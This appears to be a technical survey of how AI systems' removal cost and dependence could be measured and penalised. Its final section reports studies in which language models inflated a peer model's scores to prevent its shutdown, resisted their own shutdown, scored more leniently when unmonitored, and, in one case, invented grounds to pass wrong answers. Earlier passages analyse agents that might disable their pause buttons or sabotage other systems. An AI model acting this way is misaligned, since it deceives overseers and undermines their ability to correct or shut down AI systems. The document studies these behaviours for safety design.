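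In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern consider a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote made the difference, yet it seems wrong to say that nobody was responsible. They define a factor's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Here, five other people would have to switch before one voter became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. With a vote of 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

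Suppose the outcome in the hospital is that service reaches 130 units. If any one of the ten systems is enough to achieve this, the other nine must be removed before the tenth becomes decisive, so each system's responsibility is 1/10. If all ten are needed, each has a responsibility of 1.

| How the designers measure one system | Any one of ten is enough | The hospital needs all ten |
|---|---|---|
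| One-at-a-time difference | 0 | 70 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 7 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/10 | 1 |

A tenth of 70 is also 7, but the two methods don't always agree. If a hospital had eleven systems and needed any six, each would have a responsibility of 1/6, as in the election, and a Shapley value of about 6.4 units. Multiplying 70 by each system's responsibility and adding the results would give about 128 units, far more than the hospital could lose.

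Chockler and Halpern suggest using their measure to check fault tolerance. An engineer who wants a system to survive breakdowns should ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility. By that standard, the hospital with ten interchangeable systems is very well designed. But the measure covers only how well service survives the loss of individual systems, so it would be the same if the planners could handle 95 units without any of the systems.

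Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, the responsibility an agent would expect to bear, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman's responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank would have a blame of 0 even if he fired the live bullet. A penalty based on blame would therefore reward an agent for underestimating dependence. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead ask what someone *should* have believed. A doctor who could have tested a patient's blood pressure can't excuse a fatal prescription by saying he never checked. The hospital could likewise calculate blame using what a drill would have revealed.

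Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews these definitions and compares his account of causation with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under that test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are sufficient for the result. Each of the ten interchangeable systems counts as a cause, since any of them is sufficient without the other nine.

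### Why a fair share is too small a penalty

Shares that add up to the true loss may still fail to change what the agents do. Suppose one of the ten interchangeable systems sets the weekly plan for all of them, and its task reward is the whole hospital's service. With the earlier figures, the joint removal cost is 70 if the systems do all the scheduling and 25 if they leave one day a week to the planners. At a weight of 0.4, the planning system scores:

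| Cost in its penalty | Do all the scheduling | Leave one day to the planners |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time difference | 130 | 120 |
| Shapley value | 127.2 | 119 |
| Full joint removal cost | 102 | 110 |

The system lets the planners practise only when the full joint cost is used. With the Shapley value, it gets credit for all of the hospital's service but is penalized for only a tenth of the dependence. The designers could correct this by also dividing the service by ten, which gives scores of 10.2 and 11, or by raising the weight to 4.

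But each system's share shrinks as the group grows. If the system installed ten more interchangeable copies, its Shapley value would fall from 7 to 3.5. Even at a weight of 4, doing all the scheduling would then score 130 − 14 = 116, more than the 110 it would score by leaving a day to the planners without adding copies. Penalizing the system for the full joint cost avoids this problem, because extra copies don't change what the hospital would lose if all of them were removed.

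Wonderful life utility can already handle this kind of charge, because *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines it for any set of components. The designers can remove ten systems in the formula as easily as one. The paper also considers dividing components into "subworlds" whose members have much the same effects and share one utility.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes another approach, in which a central monitor estimates the joint penalty and then divides it among the agents. The paper considers warehouse robots that do no harm separately but block a corridor for people when several carry large shelves through it at once. Each robot's share depends on how much it could have reduced the penalty by changing only its own behaviour, and the shares always add up to the whole. If no robot could have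 reduced the penalty alone, the monitor divides it equally, so each of ten interchangeable schedulers would be assigned a penalty of 7.

The earlier *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) took a different approach and called for a mechanism to identify precisely which agent's actions produced a joint side effect. When all ten schedulers can do the same work, no single agent's actions produce the side effect.

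### Losses too small to count

An estimate can also miss dependence on a single system if that dependence is spread over many people. Suppose a national health service has 10,000 departments, each handling about one unit of service a week, and one agent helps them all. Removing the agent would reduce service by 0.007 units in every department, or 70 units in total. If the estimator ignores any effect smaller than 0.01 units, it will put the total loss at zero.

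An estimator might reasonably ignore small effects, since any action has countless trivial ones. Armstrong and Levinstein would exclude the AI's own electricity use from their list of variables, but allow the whole county's if the AI's share is "lost in the noise". They also argue that if nobody today could tell whether a particular person had lived in nineteenth-century London, that person's impact was very low.

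This isn't true of a million Londoners together, even if it may be true of one. Suppose the health service has 10,000 departments, and each one's weekly figure varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could find a fall of 0.007 in one department's records. But if the departments vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of only 10, so the same fall in every department would lower the total by 70, which would be obvious.

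One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact would detect this. It is the amount of randomly sampled data about the world that an ideal reasoner would need before the evidence favoured the AI's presence or absence by more than ten to one. If the reasoner knew the normal level for each of the 10,000 departments, a week's records from about 940 of them would typically be enough to show the loss. The AI is not an ideal reasoner, so it would still have to estimate this figure.

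The order of calculation matters more than the precision of the records. If the health service rounded every department's service to the nearest 0.01, the recorded figure would drop by 0.01 in about seven departments in ten when the agent was removed, and the total loss would still be about 70. The loss disappears from the estimate only if the estimator calculates each department's loss separately and then discards the small ones.

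The remedy is to add up the effects before applying any threshold. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's work with robots, for example, the monitor compares the *joint* penalty with its tolerance before dividing it among the robots. But adding up the effects also adds up shared errors. If the estimator is too optimistic by 0.007 units in every department, its total will be wrong by 70.

### Which systems belong to the group

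Basing the penalty on joint removal solves the arithmetic problem, but the designers must decide which systems to remove together. Ten systems have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and testing each for a week would take nearly twenty years. A model could estimate the effects faster, but the number of subsets doubles with every added system. For this reason, Rustagi and Saisubramanian rate the Shapley value as impractical for a few hundred agents and the one-at-a-time difference as practical. Li and colleagues also chose the one-at-a-time method partly to avoid going through subsets.

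The hospital doesn't need all 1,024 figures. If the systems are interchangeable, only the number removed matters, which leaves eleven cases. The penalty requires only one figure, the loss from removing the whole group. If every system is useful, that figure is also an upper limit on the loss from removing any part of the group. For other decisions, the managers could estimate the loss for just the few subsets they might have to remove together, such as all the systems from one supplier or all those built on one model.

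Deciding what belongs in the whole group is harder, but another measure in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper could help. For each of a large set of utility functions, it compares the utility someone would expect knowing that the AI is on with the utility they would expect knowing that it is off. Both expectations can also take other facts about the world as given. The AI's impact is the largest difference for any of these functions and any set of added facts.

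The added facts could include which other systems are running. If nine of the ten interchangeable schedulers are off, turning the tenth on or off makes a difference of 70 units, so the measure would give each scheduler the full 70. It would also register Alice, since one of the added facts could be that Bob is on. The facts that produce the large difference also show which other systems belong to the group.

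Checking the systems in pairs would not be enough. With the other eight schedulers running, removing one does no harm whether its partner is on or off, so every pair would look unconnected. The estimate has to cover cases where nearly the whole group is missing, and the hospital has the least evidence about those cases.

The measure can also include too much. If the estimator can add any facts at all, they could describe a week in which every computer has failed and half the planners are ill, and then the wall calendar would matter a great deal. Designers would have to restrict the facts to situations they think could really arise. They could also exclude any system that matters less to the hospital's future than the departure of one experienced planner. These are matters of judgement, and a supplier that wants to avoid the penalty will argue that its product belongs outside the group. If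 the agent's own world model determines which systems belong to the group, an error there can reduce the penalty as easily as an error in the planners' predicted performance.

### Charging a newcomer

Suppose an eleventh interchangeable system arrives after the planners have lost their skills. The joint removal cost is 70 both before and after it arrives, so the newcomer created none of the loss. A successor that inherits dependence from an old agent didn't create the loss either, but the newcomer also has to work beside ten systems that it doesn't control.

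Penalizing the newcomer for the full joint cost may have no useful effect on its choices. If the newcomer passes a day's work to the planners but the other ten systems take it, the planners get no practice. The newcomer then loses the same 28 points whatever it does with its own share of the work. It could reduce the penalty by stopping the other systems from taking the day's work meant for the planners. At a weight of 0.4, this would raise its score from 102 to 110, so it would have a reason to sabotage those systems.

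Turner described this difficulty in an early post, *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*. An agent penalized for other agents' effects has a reason to restrain them, which Turner calls being "clingy". An agent penalized only for its own effects can avoid the penalty by getting others to do the damage. Turner suspected that any neat solution would either withhold some information from the agent or use something equivalent to the Shapley value. A Shapley value would lower the newcomer's cost from 70 to about 6.4 and weaken its motive for sabotage, but it would equally weaken the motive to let the planners practise.

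The managers can avoid this conflict by reserving one day a week for the planners and barring all eleven systems from that day's work. Then no system has to restrain another to reduce the joint cost. The managers would have to enforce the rule themselves, because any system whose own penalty didn't cover the full joint cost would still score higher by resuming work on that day.

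## Nayebi's belief-based penalty and a human-power objective

When designers weigh a removal-cost penalty against the task reward, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for any amount of dependence on the agent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead ranks the agent's objectives so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a safety objective.

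A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi starts from five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, must not cause the button to be pressed, must build only agents that obey shutdown commands, and must otherwise pursue its goal.

### Five ranked objectives

The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which neither the agent nor the human sees everything. The agent disables the switch if it acts at once, and it can also send messages. Its score has five terms. The last column gives the effect on each term if the hospital's planners lose their skills while the managers approve every schedule.

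| Rank | Term | What it measures | Effect of the lost skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | None |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | None |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | None |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary values | Depends on the auxiliary values |
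| 5 | Task | Usefulness, between −B and B | None while the agent runs |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ in falling order. Three further conditions keep the lower terms from outvoting the higher ones:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty the caution term can give. If B and c are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all the conditions.

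Theorem 1 covers a single round and an agent that maximises this score exactly. Such an agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and has no impact on the auxiliary values, and it does its task as well as it can within those limits. The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and replaces those actions with waiting. For each unit of probability moved, this raises the score by at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is 1 with the weights above. Similar replacements rule out lies and impact, although the one for impact assumes that the agent always has some truthful message with no impact.

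The switch-access term can't measure dependence, because pressing the button turns the agent off whether the planners can handle 60 units or 95. In Clark's terms, it protects the managers' capacity to intervene but not their propensity to.

Truthfulness doesn't help much either, because it covers only what the agent communicates, not its internal estimates. If the managers ask the agent for its removal cost, a wrong figure counts as a lie, but silence or a range wide enough to include the true figure counts as truthful. Any protection against dependence has to come from the caution term.

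### Removal cost as an auxiliary value

Ordinary AUP measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of extra goals. Nayebi's *belief-AUP* adapts it to an agent that can't observe the state of the world and has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible state. Each auxiliary value uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. With k of them, the penalty is

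BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σ |E_b∅[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

The belief b′ describes the next state after the agent's move and the human's reply, and E_b′[uᵢ] is the value of uᵢ the agent expects under that belief. The baseline, b∅, was the agent's current belief in the first version of the paper, from July 2025. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi replaced it with a forecast of one step in which the agent does nothing and everything else carries on. With this change, the agent is no longer penalized for the loss of planners who would have retired anyway.

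The proofs don't depend on which auxiliary values the designers choose, so the hospital could add removal cost:

u = 1 − removal cost/100

Suppose the planners can still handle 95 units without the agent, so the removal cost is 35. The agent proposes a plan that will reduce that to 60 units and raise the removal cost to 70. The true change in u is 0.35. If the agent believes the cost will rise only to 40, it calculates a change of 0.05.

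This error can occur even when every assumption of Theorem 1 holds. The agent's belief can be the best estimate from the available evidence, and right on average for hospitals with similar records, but wrong about this one. The caution term is then correct as defined, even though real dependence grows by 35 units. If the agent later learns the true cost of 70 from the hospital's records, it starts the next round from that belief, so the 30 units it missed become part of the new baseline and never enter the penalty.

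Nayebi suggests that "held-out monitors" could estimate the baseline in practice. The agent would still supply the other half of the comparison, which is its forecast of what its own action will do.

Averaging also dilutes the penalty. If removal cost is one of ten auxiliary values and the other nine don't change, the true penalty is 0.035 and the agent calculates 0.005. A strict ranking can still make either penalty decisive, but only with larger weights. The third condition requires α₄ to be more than 57 times Bα₅ if the smallest penalty is 0.035, and more than 400 times if it is 0.005. Designers could avoid the dilution by using the largest change instead of the average.

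A strict ranking also makes it more important to measure lost fallback instead of the whole removal cost. Otherwise, whenever the agent had a lower-impact option, it would have to reject any service improvement that raised the removal cost, even if the planners stayed fully practised.

Another problem is that the formula takes absolute values, so it penalizes improvements as well as harm. Once the planners are out of practice, a training course that cut the removal cost from 70 to 25 would change u by 0.45, so the agent would be penalized more for repairing the damage than for causing it. For this auxiliary value, the designers would have to penalize only changes for the worse.

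### Growth in small steps

Over fifty weeks without practice, the removal cost might rise by 0.7 units a week, from 35 to 70. Each week changes u by 0.007, and the fifty changes add up to 0.35, the same total that a sudden rise would produce. So an agent can't escape the penalty merely by spreading the loss over a year.

With the February 2026 baseline, the total is the same only if the agent doing nothing for a week would have prevented that week's loss. Doing nothing would not have prevented it if the planners had already moved to other duties, as in the earlier example of stepwise baselines.

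Discounting somewhat reduces the penalty for slow growth. If each week counts for 99 per cent of the one before, the fifty changes add up to about 0.28.

Small steps also raise the weight that the ranking needs. Averaged over ten auxiliary values, a week's change is 0.0007, so α₄ would have to be about 2,900 times Bα₅. Nayebi offers two ways to keep the weights manageable when the smallest penalty is tiny. One ignores any penalty up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the planners would lose 35 units of capacity in weekly steps without any penalty. The other rounds every penalty up to a multiple of some unit. With a unit of 0.001, fifty weekly steps would add up to a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.035 for a sudden rise. For dependence, the designers should choose rounding up.

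Learning error can hide small steps too. Theorem 2 covers a single round in which the agent uses a learned version of its score, and gives an upper bound on the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an impact. If the only error is in the caution term and never exceeds e, the theorem's bound on the probability of an impact is always more than 4e/c. A larger weight on caution can't bring the bound below 4e/c, because the weight multiplies the error as well as the penalty.

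With c at 0.0007, this limit is informative only if e is below 0.000175. If the other nine auxiliary values are exact, the agent has to predict the week's change of 0.7 units to within about 0.18 units. A learned term that always returned zero would be wrong by only 0.0007 in any one week, which would count as excellent on most tests.

### Average error and worst error

The abstract states the result for safety terms "learned to mean-squared error ε", but the theorems rest on a much stronger assumption, that the error in the learned score stays below a fixed limit for *every* possible history. The appendix to the first version uses this assumption at the start of the proof of Theorem 2 and again for the multi-round game.

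Mean-squared error is an average, so a few bad cases hardly affect it. Suppose the agent's estimate of u is exact for 9,999 of 10,000 plans, but for the last plan it estimates a change of 0.05 when the true change is 0.35. The mean-squared error is 0.000009, equivalent to a typical error of 0.003, while the error on that one plan is 0.3, a hundred times larger. Someone who picked plans at random would almost never pick that one, but the results on model exploitation suggest that a planner searching all 10,000 for the best score is likely to choose it.

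A bound over all histories would rule this out, but no finite test can establish one for untried histories, which usually include the one in which people remove the agent. The first version described the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning work of data coverage and generalisation, but that work includes most of the original problem when the planner searches and the removal never happens.

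In the first version, Nayebi also called the design "the first implementable framework for corrigibility" and proposed calculating the caution term for language models from distances between their internal representations, so the agent would again be estimating the term itself. In November 2025 Nayebi revised the abstract to claim the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, and in the published version added that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

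### A thousand rounds

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to a game of T rounds, with later rounds discounted by a factor γ. It further assumes that the gain from replacing a bad action in the present round exceeds the largest loss the replacement could cause across all later rounds. This assumption is needed because replacing one action changes everything that follows.

The appendix acknowledges that no choice of weights achieves this when γ is one half or more, and suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range. Clipping every round equally would not be enough, since it would limit the present gain as well as the later losses.

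The appendix puts the highest workable γ for the caution term at one third, which seems too high. The first three weights are each larger than the fourth, so the four add up to more than 4α₄, and the assumption can hold only if γ is below one ninth. An agent with that discount would give next week less than a ninth of the weight of this week, while planners take about fifty weeks to lose their skills.

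Suppose that the designers find some other way to meet the assumption at a discount of 0.99. The probability that the agent ever breaks one of the rules is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (γ^−T − 1)/(γ^−1 − 1)

ε_model is the largest error in the learned score, ε_ctrl is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible, and C depends on the weights. The last factor grows with the length of the game. For fifty rounds it is about 65, and for 1,000 rounds it is about 2.3 million. If planning is perfect and C is 1, keeping the limit to 1 per cent over 1,000 rounds requires a model error of about one part in a hundred billion.

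The factor is so large because the proof derives the agent's behaviour from its total score. A violation in round 1,000 hardly lowers a discounted total, so an agent can be very close to optimal and still break the rules late in the game. The formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the real rate could be far lower.

Theorem 3 also covers gradual loss of control. It uses an imaginary meter, L, that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when people have lost control completely. If the agent breaks no rules, the probability that L passes λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For a λ of 0.9 and fifty rounds, this upper limit is about 99 per cent, so the guarantee is true but gives the managers almost no information.

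The last part of the theorem measures the benefit to people against shutting the agent down at the start. This is a useful baseline for the hospital, because a faulty agent worth 80 units would count as a loss against the original 100. But the theorem guarantees a benefit only if the agent's usefulness in its worst safe round is at least B, the most it could earn in any round. Every safe round would therefore have to earn the maximum, and even then the formula allows no error.

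### What spawned agents inherit

In the multi-round game, the agent can also start new agents. Nayebi defines this action so that every new agent receives the same five terms and weights. A standby scheduler started this way would wait for approval, tell the truth and leave its own switch working, and so would any agent it started.

The rule covers only agents that this action creates. It doesn't apply to a system from another supplier or a successor the managers choose. It also wouldn't cover a program that the agent wrote and a staff member later installed.

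Even a standby that inherits everything can hide how much the hospital depends on the two systems. If the agent and the standby each calculate a removal cost that assumes only they are removed, neither incurs a significant penalty, because the other would still be available. Designers would have to give both systems the same auxiliary value, based on what people could do without either of them.

Nayebi then considers agents whose values someone has overwritten. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the criteria. For any program P, one could build an agent that violates them if and only if P finishes running. A universal checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed is impossible.

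The result rules out a checker that works for all agents over unlimited time. It doesn't rule out verifying one particular agent, and it doesn't directly affect whether a hospital can estimate what it would lose next week. Nayebi shows that, for a fixed number of steps, a checker can reach a verdict in reasonable time by simulating the agent many times. The procedure in the appendix passes the agent if violations appear in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so it could pass one that misbehaves in a tenth of them.

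The checker also needs a complete description of the environment. If the simulated planners never forget anything, a fifty-week simulation will show no loss of fallback, however many times the checker runs it.

### Rewarding people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, drop the separate task altogether and make people's power the agent's whole objective. The agent doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, and estimates the probability V that the person would achieve each one. The person's power, in bits, is

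W = log₂ Σ V²

Squaring gives reliable options more weight than unreliable ones. Someone who can pick any one of eight goals and be sure of achieving it has 3 bits of power. The objective then combines everyone's power over time, giving the most weight to the people with the least power.

The human-power objective does not directly remedy dependence, because the agent calculates V under its own policy and so counts in full any power that people hold only through the agent. Suppose a hospital manager has eight possible goals for next month's wards, and the agent can deliver any of them. The manager then has 3 bits of power while the agent runs. Without the agent, the planners could at first deliver any of four goals, which is 2 bits, but after a year without practice they can deliver only one, which is 0 bits. Removing the agent would take away 1 bit before that year and all 3 bits after it,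 but the objective scores both cases the same.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) set out a later version of the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They derive the formulas from a longer list of axioms but still calculate people's abilities under the agent's policy. They criticise AUP for measuring what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, rather than what people can do. A removal-cost penalty also needs a measure of what people could do without the agent, which these formulas don't provide.

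One calculation in the 2025 paper is more cautious. When the agent predicts how a person will behave, it assumes that the person expects the worst action the agent has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the agent a reason to make clear commitments, such as labelling its buttons. The assumption affects the agent's prediction of what people will do, but the agent still uses its actual policy to calculate what they can achieve.

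Sometimes the objective leaves people independent anyway. In a small grid world, a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the grid, and only the robot could open it. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. After that, the human no longer needed the robot. But this was the robot's only way to help. If it could instead have carried the human through the door whenever asked, the objective would have given it no reason to prefer leaving the door open.

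### When the agent imagines its own absence

In the paper's analysis of shutdown, an agent that can disable both its pause button and its destroy button would usually leave only the pause button working. Destroying the agent would permanently take away its help, so it would enable the destroy button only if it thought people were very unlikely to press it. An agent that believed it greatly empowered people might disable the pause button too. People who can do little for themselves lose more power when the agent stops, so their dependence gives it more reason to disable the buttons.

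Heitzig and Potham say that reducing dependence would take another design change. The designers could force the agent to assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start minimising people's power. The equivalent for removal is to make the agent assume a small chance that the managers will switch it off.

With a single person and the settings from the grid-world experiment, the agent's reward is −X^−1.1, where X is the sum of V² over all the goals. Suppose that leaving the planners some of the work reduces the manager's options from eight to seven while the agent runs:

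| Plan | Options with the agent | Reward | Options without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the scheduling | 8 | −0.102 | 1 | −1 |
| Leave some work to the planners | 7 | −0.118 | 4 | −0.218 |

Doing all the work itself is better if the agent expects to run every week, but leaving some to the planners is better if the designers make it assume that it will be absent in more than about 2 per cent of weeks. This threshold is low because the objective puts so much weight on people with almost no power.

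The agent can't lower the assumed chance of absence, since the designers set it, but its world model still predicts what would happen in the weeks it is absent. If the model wrongly predicts that unpractised planners would have four options, practice seems to add nothing, however often the agent expects to be absent. A standby program would also protect the manager's options just as well as practice does, unless the designers make the agent assume that the standby stops too.

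Heitzig and Potham recognise the danger of a convenient but inaccurate world model, and call the result "wishful thinking". They are particularly concerned about the numbers that describe human behaviour, such as β, which measures how reliably a person picks the best option. People choose badly when they have too many options, so their formula puts the ideal number to offer at about e^β − 1. If the agent thinks the manager's β is 3, it will offer her 19 draft plans and credit her with 2.4 bits of power. If her β is really 2, the 19 drafts give her only 0.7 bits, and six would have given her 1.1.

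They have the agent choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, partly to limit the damage from anything their measure misses. If the first column of rewards gave the long-run values of the two plans, the agent would do all the scheduling about two times in three under the experiment's settings. The planners would get some practice the rest of the time, even if the agent's model showed no benefit from it.

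## Language models that inflate the scores deciding another model's shutdown

In the cases so far, the removal cost is a number inside a planning program. If the hospital's agent runs on a language model, the managers could instead ask the agent, or a second model that works on the same wards, how much service they would lose without the agent. Either model might have a good estimate and still report a different one.

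Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested a related case in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They asked language models to assess another model, the "peer", which a fictional company would shut down if its marks were too low. The eight assessors were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two Google models (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5). All eight acted to protect the peer in some runs, sometimes by inflating its marks. Models in the study also interfered with shutdowns more directly. The rates of 97 and 99.7 per cent that Kahn (2026) quotes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* measure that direct interference, not inflated marks.

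### Marking a model that deserves to fail

In one task, the assessor summarises a year of financial data for the peer and gives it a grade from A to C under the company's guidelines. The data show steady losses, so the guidelines call for a C, which triggers the shutdown. In another, the assessor marks twenty of the peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company retires the peer if the total falls below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that should fail, and ran this task with factual questions, word associations, and harmless text that stood in for harmful answers.

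Nobody tells the assessor to protect the peer. The record of their past work together appears in a company file, in both that file and the assessor's instructions, or in a summary in the assessor's memory. It includes a trust score out of ten, which is 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

A model can also mark a wrong answer as right by mistake, so the study reports score inflation as the difference from a baseline. For example, if a model passed a failing peer in 12 per cent of baseline runs and 40 per cent of runs with a trusted peer, its inflation rate would be 28 percentage points. Another scenario compares the marks a model gives when told that people are monitoring it with those it gives when it believes they are not.

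The researchers ran each combination of model, scenario and peer 50 times, enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. A model that inflates the score half the time could easily do so in anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent of 50 runs. The measured difference between two such samples could be off by 20 points.

### Its own shutdown and a peer's

The models also acted to prevent their own shutdown, and did so more when they knew that a peer existed. Yang measured this in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, in a separate experiment with four models, three of them older than most of those in the main study. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1 per cent of cases when the scenario mentioned no peer and in 43 per cent when it mentioned one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. Of the four models, some overrode the decision, some refused on principle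 and some complied.

If the hospital tested its scheduling agent alone, it might find that the agent reports honestly on itself, but that result might not hold once the agent worked alongside other agents.

Potter and colleagues also found that models protected even a peer they recognised as uncooperative, but protected a cooperative one more. This complicates a hospital's choice of which model should assess its scheduling agent. A bed-management model that has worked with the agent every day for a year probably has the most information about how the wards would cope without it. But it would also have the longest record of successful cooperation with the agent, and the assessors were most lenient towards cooperative peers.

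### Repeating the experiment

A second team repeated the main tests from *Peer preservation in LLMs* on five of the same models. The assessors again biased their scores in the peer's favour, regardless of their history with it, and in most scenarios the bias increased with the trust score.

The sizes were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash on their own unchanged set-up, they also got different values from those they had published. The second team suspects that Google changed something behind the model's public interface, which outsiders can't check. If a hospital tested a model's honesty in spring, the results could similarly be out of date by autumn.

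The team also tested five sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5. The smaller models tended to misbehave more, though the rate did not fall at every step up in size. The team suggests that small models may be worse at noticing that they are in a test, so the larger ones might only look more honest.

### Why a model might do it

Kahn lists the explanations that the original paper leaves open: role-playing, patterns copied from training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real tendency to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told him that her team does not know which is right.

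The replication makes special loyalty among AIs look less likely. The team replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the rates of score inflation for humans and AIs did not differ significantly, though with samples this small, a moderate difference could still exist. The result fits a general reluctance to cause harm, and so do the refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

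The result is also consistent with models imitating their training text. Stories in which one machine saves another would explain leniency towards AIs only, but the training text also includes a great deal about people covering for their colleagues.

Another experiment complicates the harm explanation. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three models judged whether answers were safe, and some prompts told them the consequences of their verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 called about a fifth fewer answers unsafe when told that its verdicts could lead to another model's retraining. Of the 72 comparisons, 58 showed more leniency or no change. The paper predicted stricter verdicts when the stated consequence was deployment, but all three judges tended to become more lenient there too. In one group of answers, DeepSeek-R1's share of unsafe verdicts fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent. A judge worried about harm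 to the public should have become stricter. These verdicts look more like favouritism towards the model being judged, or general leniency whenever a verdict has consequences.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics argue the models may have recognised a simulation and the results may reflect how the researchers built it. This criticism has some force, because it would be odd for a company's records to contain scores of how far two programs trust each other beside a rule for shutting one of them down. A model trained to work out what its user wants could take them as a cue.

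Song's team has answers to part of this. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that models mostly stop scheming to save themselves once the prompt no longer stresses how important their goal is. Song says her prompts didn't do this. Her team also ran one scenario that didn't involve marking in software that companies use to run real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved frequently, although the story they gave it was still invented.

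Yujin Potter replied, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." But the researchers' publicity was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes their claim that the models "went to extraordinary lengths to preserve" the peer, which most readers would take as a statement about motive.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in seven settings where one model's choices could benefit or harm another. The models often acted as if the other's welfare mattered to them. Cassel and colleagues call this *apparent* regard because its cause is hard to establish from behaviour.

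Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism. She is right that the managers get a bad number in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models were responding to an artificial story, the problem might be small in a real hospital. If they were reluctant to cause harm, it might help not to mention the consequences in the question. If they were trying to preserve the peer, they might work out the consequences even when the question didn't mention them.

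### A false report or a false belief

Suppose a model reports to the managers that the planners could handle 95 units a week without the agent, when the true figure is 60. This is a *false report* if the model's own estimate is near 60. If its best estimate is 95, the model has a *false belief* and can mislead the managers without lying. The errors in world models examined earlier are false beliefs.

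The marking experiments provide good evidence that models deliberately reported false scores in at least some runs. The researchers gave the models a scratch pad for reasoning and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical grounds for marking wrong answers as right, and noted that this would lift its peer above the threshold. A model that had misjudged the answers would have had no reason to mention the threshold.

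Comparing monitored and unmonitored runs is useful for the same reason. A model that marks accurately when it thinks people are watching, but generously when it thinks they aren't, is evidently able to mark accurately. The second team measured this gap in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish the stages of its training. The gap grew from 0.7 percentage points at the first stage the team could test to 5.0 in the finished model, while the total misbehaviour the team measured stayed about the same. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that training can change the form of the problem without removing it.

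The effect of trust is weaker evidence. Random slips wouldn't depend on the peer's record, so the inflated marks are not random. But a human examiner may sincerely think better of an essay by a student she likes, and a model could have a similar bias.

Written reasoning also has limits as evidence, because it may leave out what actually produced the answer, and writing it can turn a false report into something like a belief. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so once it has argued for accepting a wrong answer, its later scores may follow from that argument. The second team classified the reasoning of two Kimi models and found that they usually noted a conflict with their instructions and then justified what they did. However, the team's published examples come from a scenario with no scoring, and knowing that an action breaks an instruction is different from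 knowing that a number is false.

In the hospital, the managers could try several checks:

| Check | If the model is misreporting | If the model is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the planners can do, without mentioning the agent's removal | The answer falls towards 60 | The answer stays near 95 |
| See how the model prepares for a week when the agent is down for maintenance | It books temporary staff | It books nobody |
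| Switch the agent off for a week | The planners handle 60 | The planners handle 60 |

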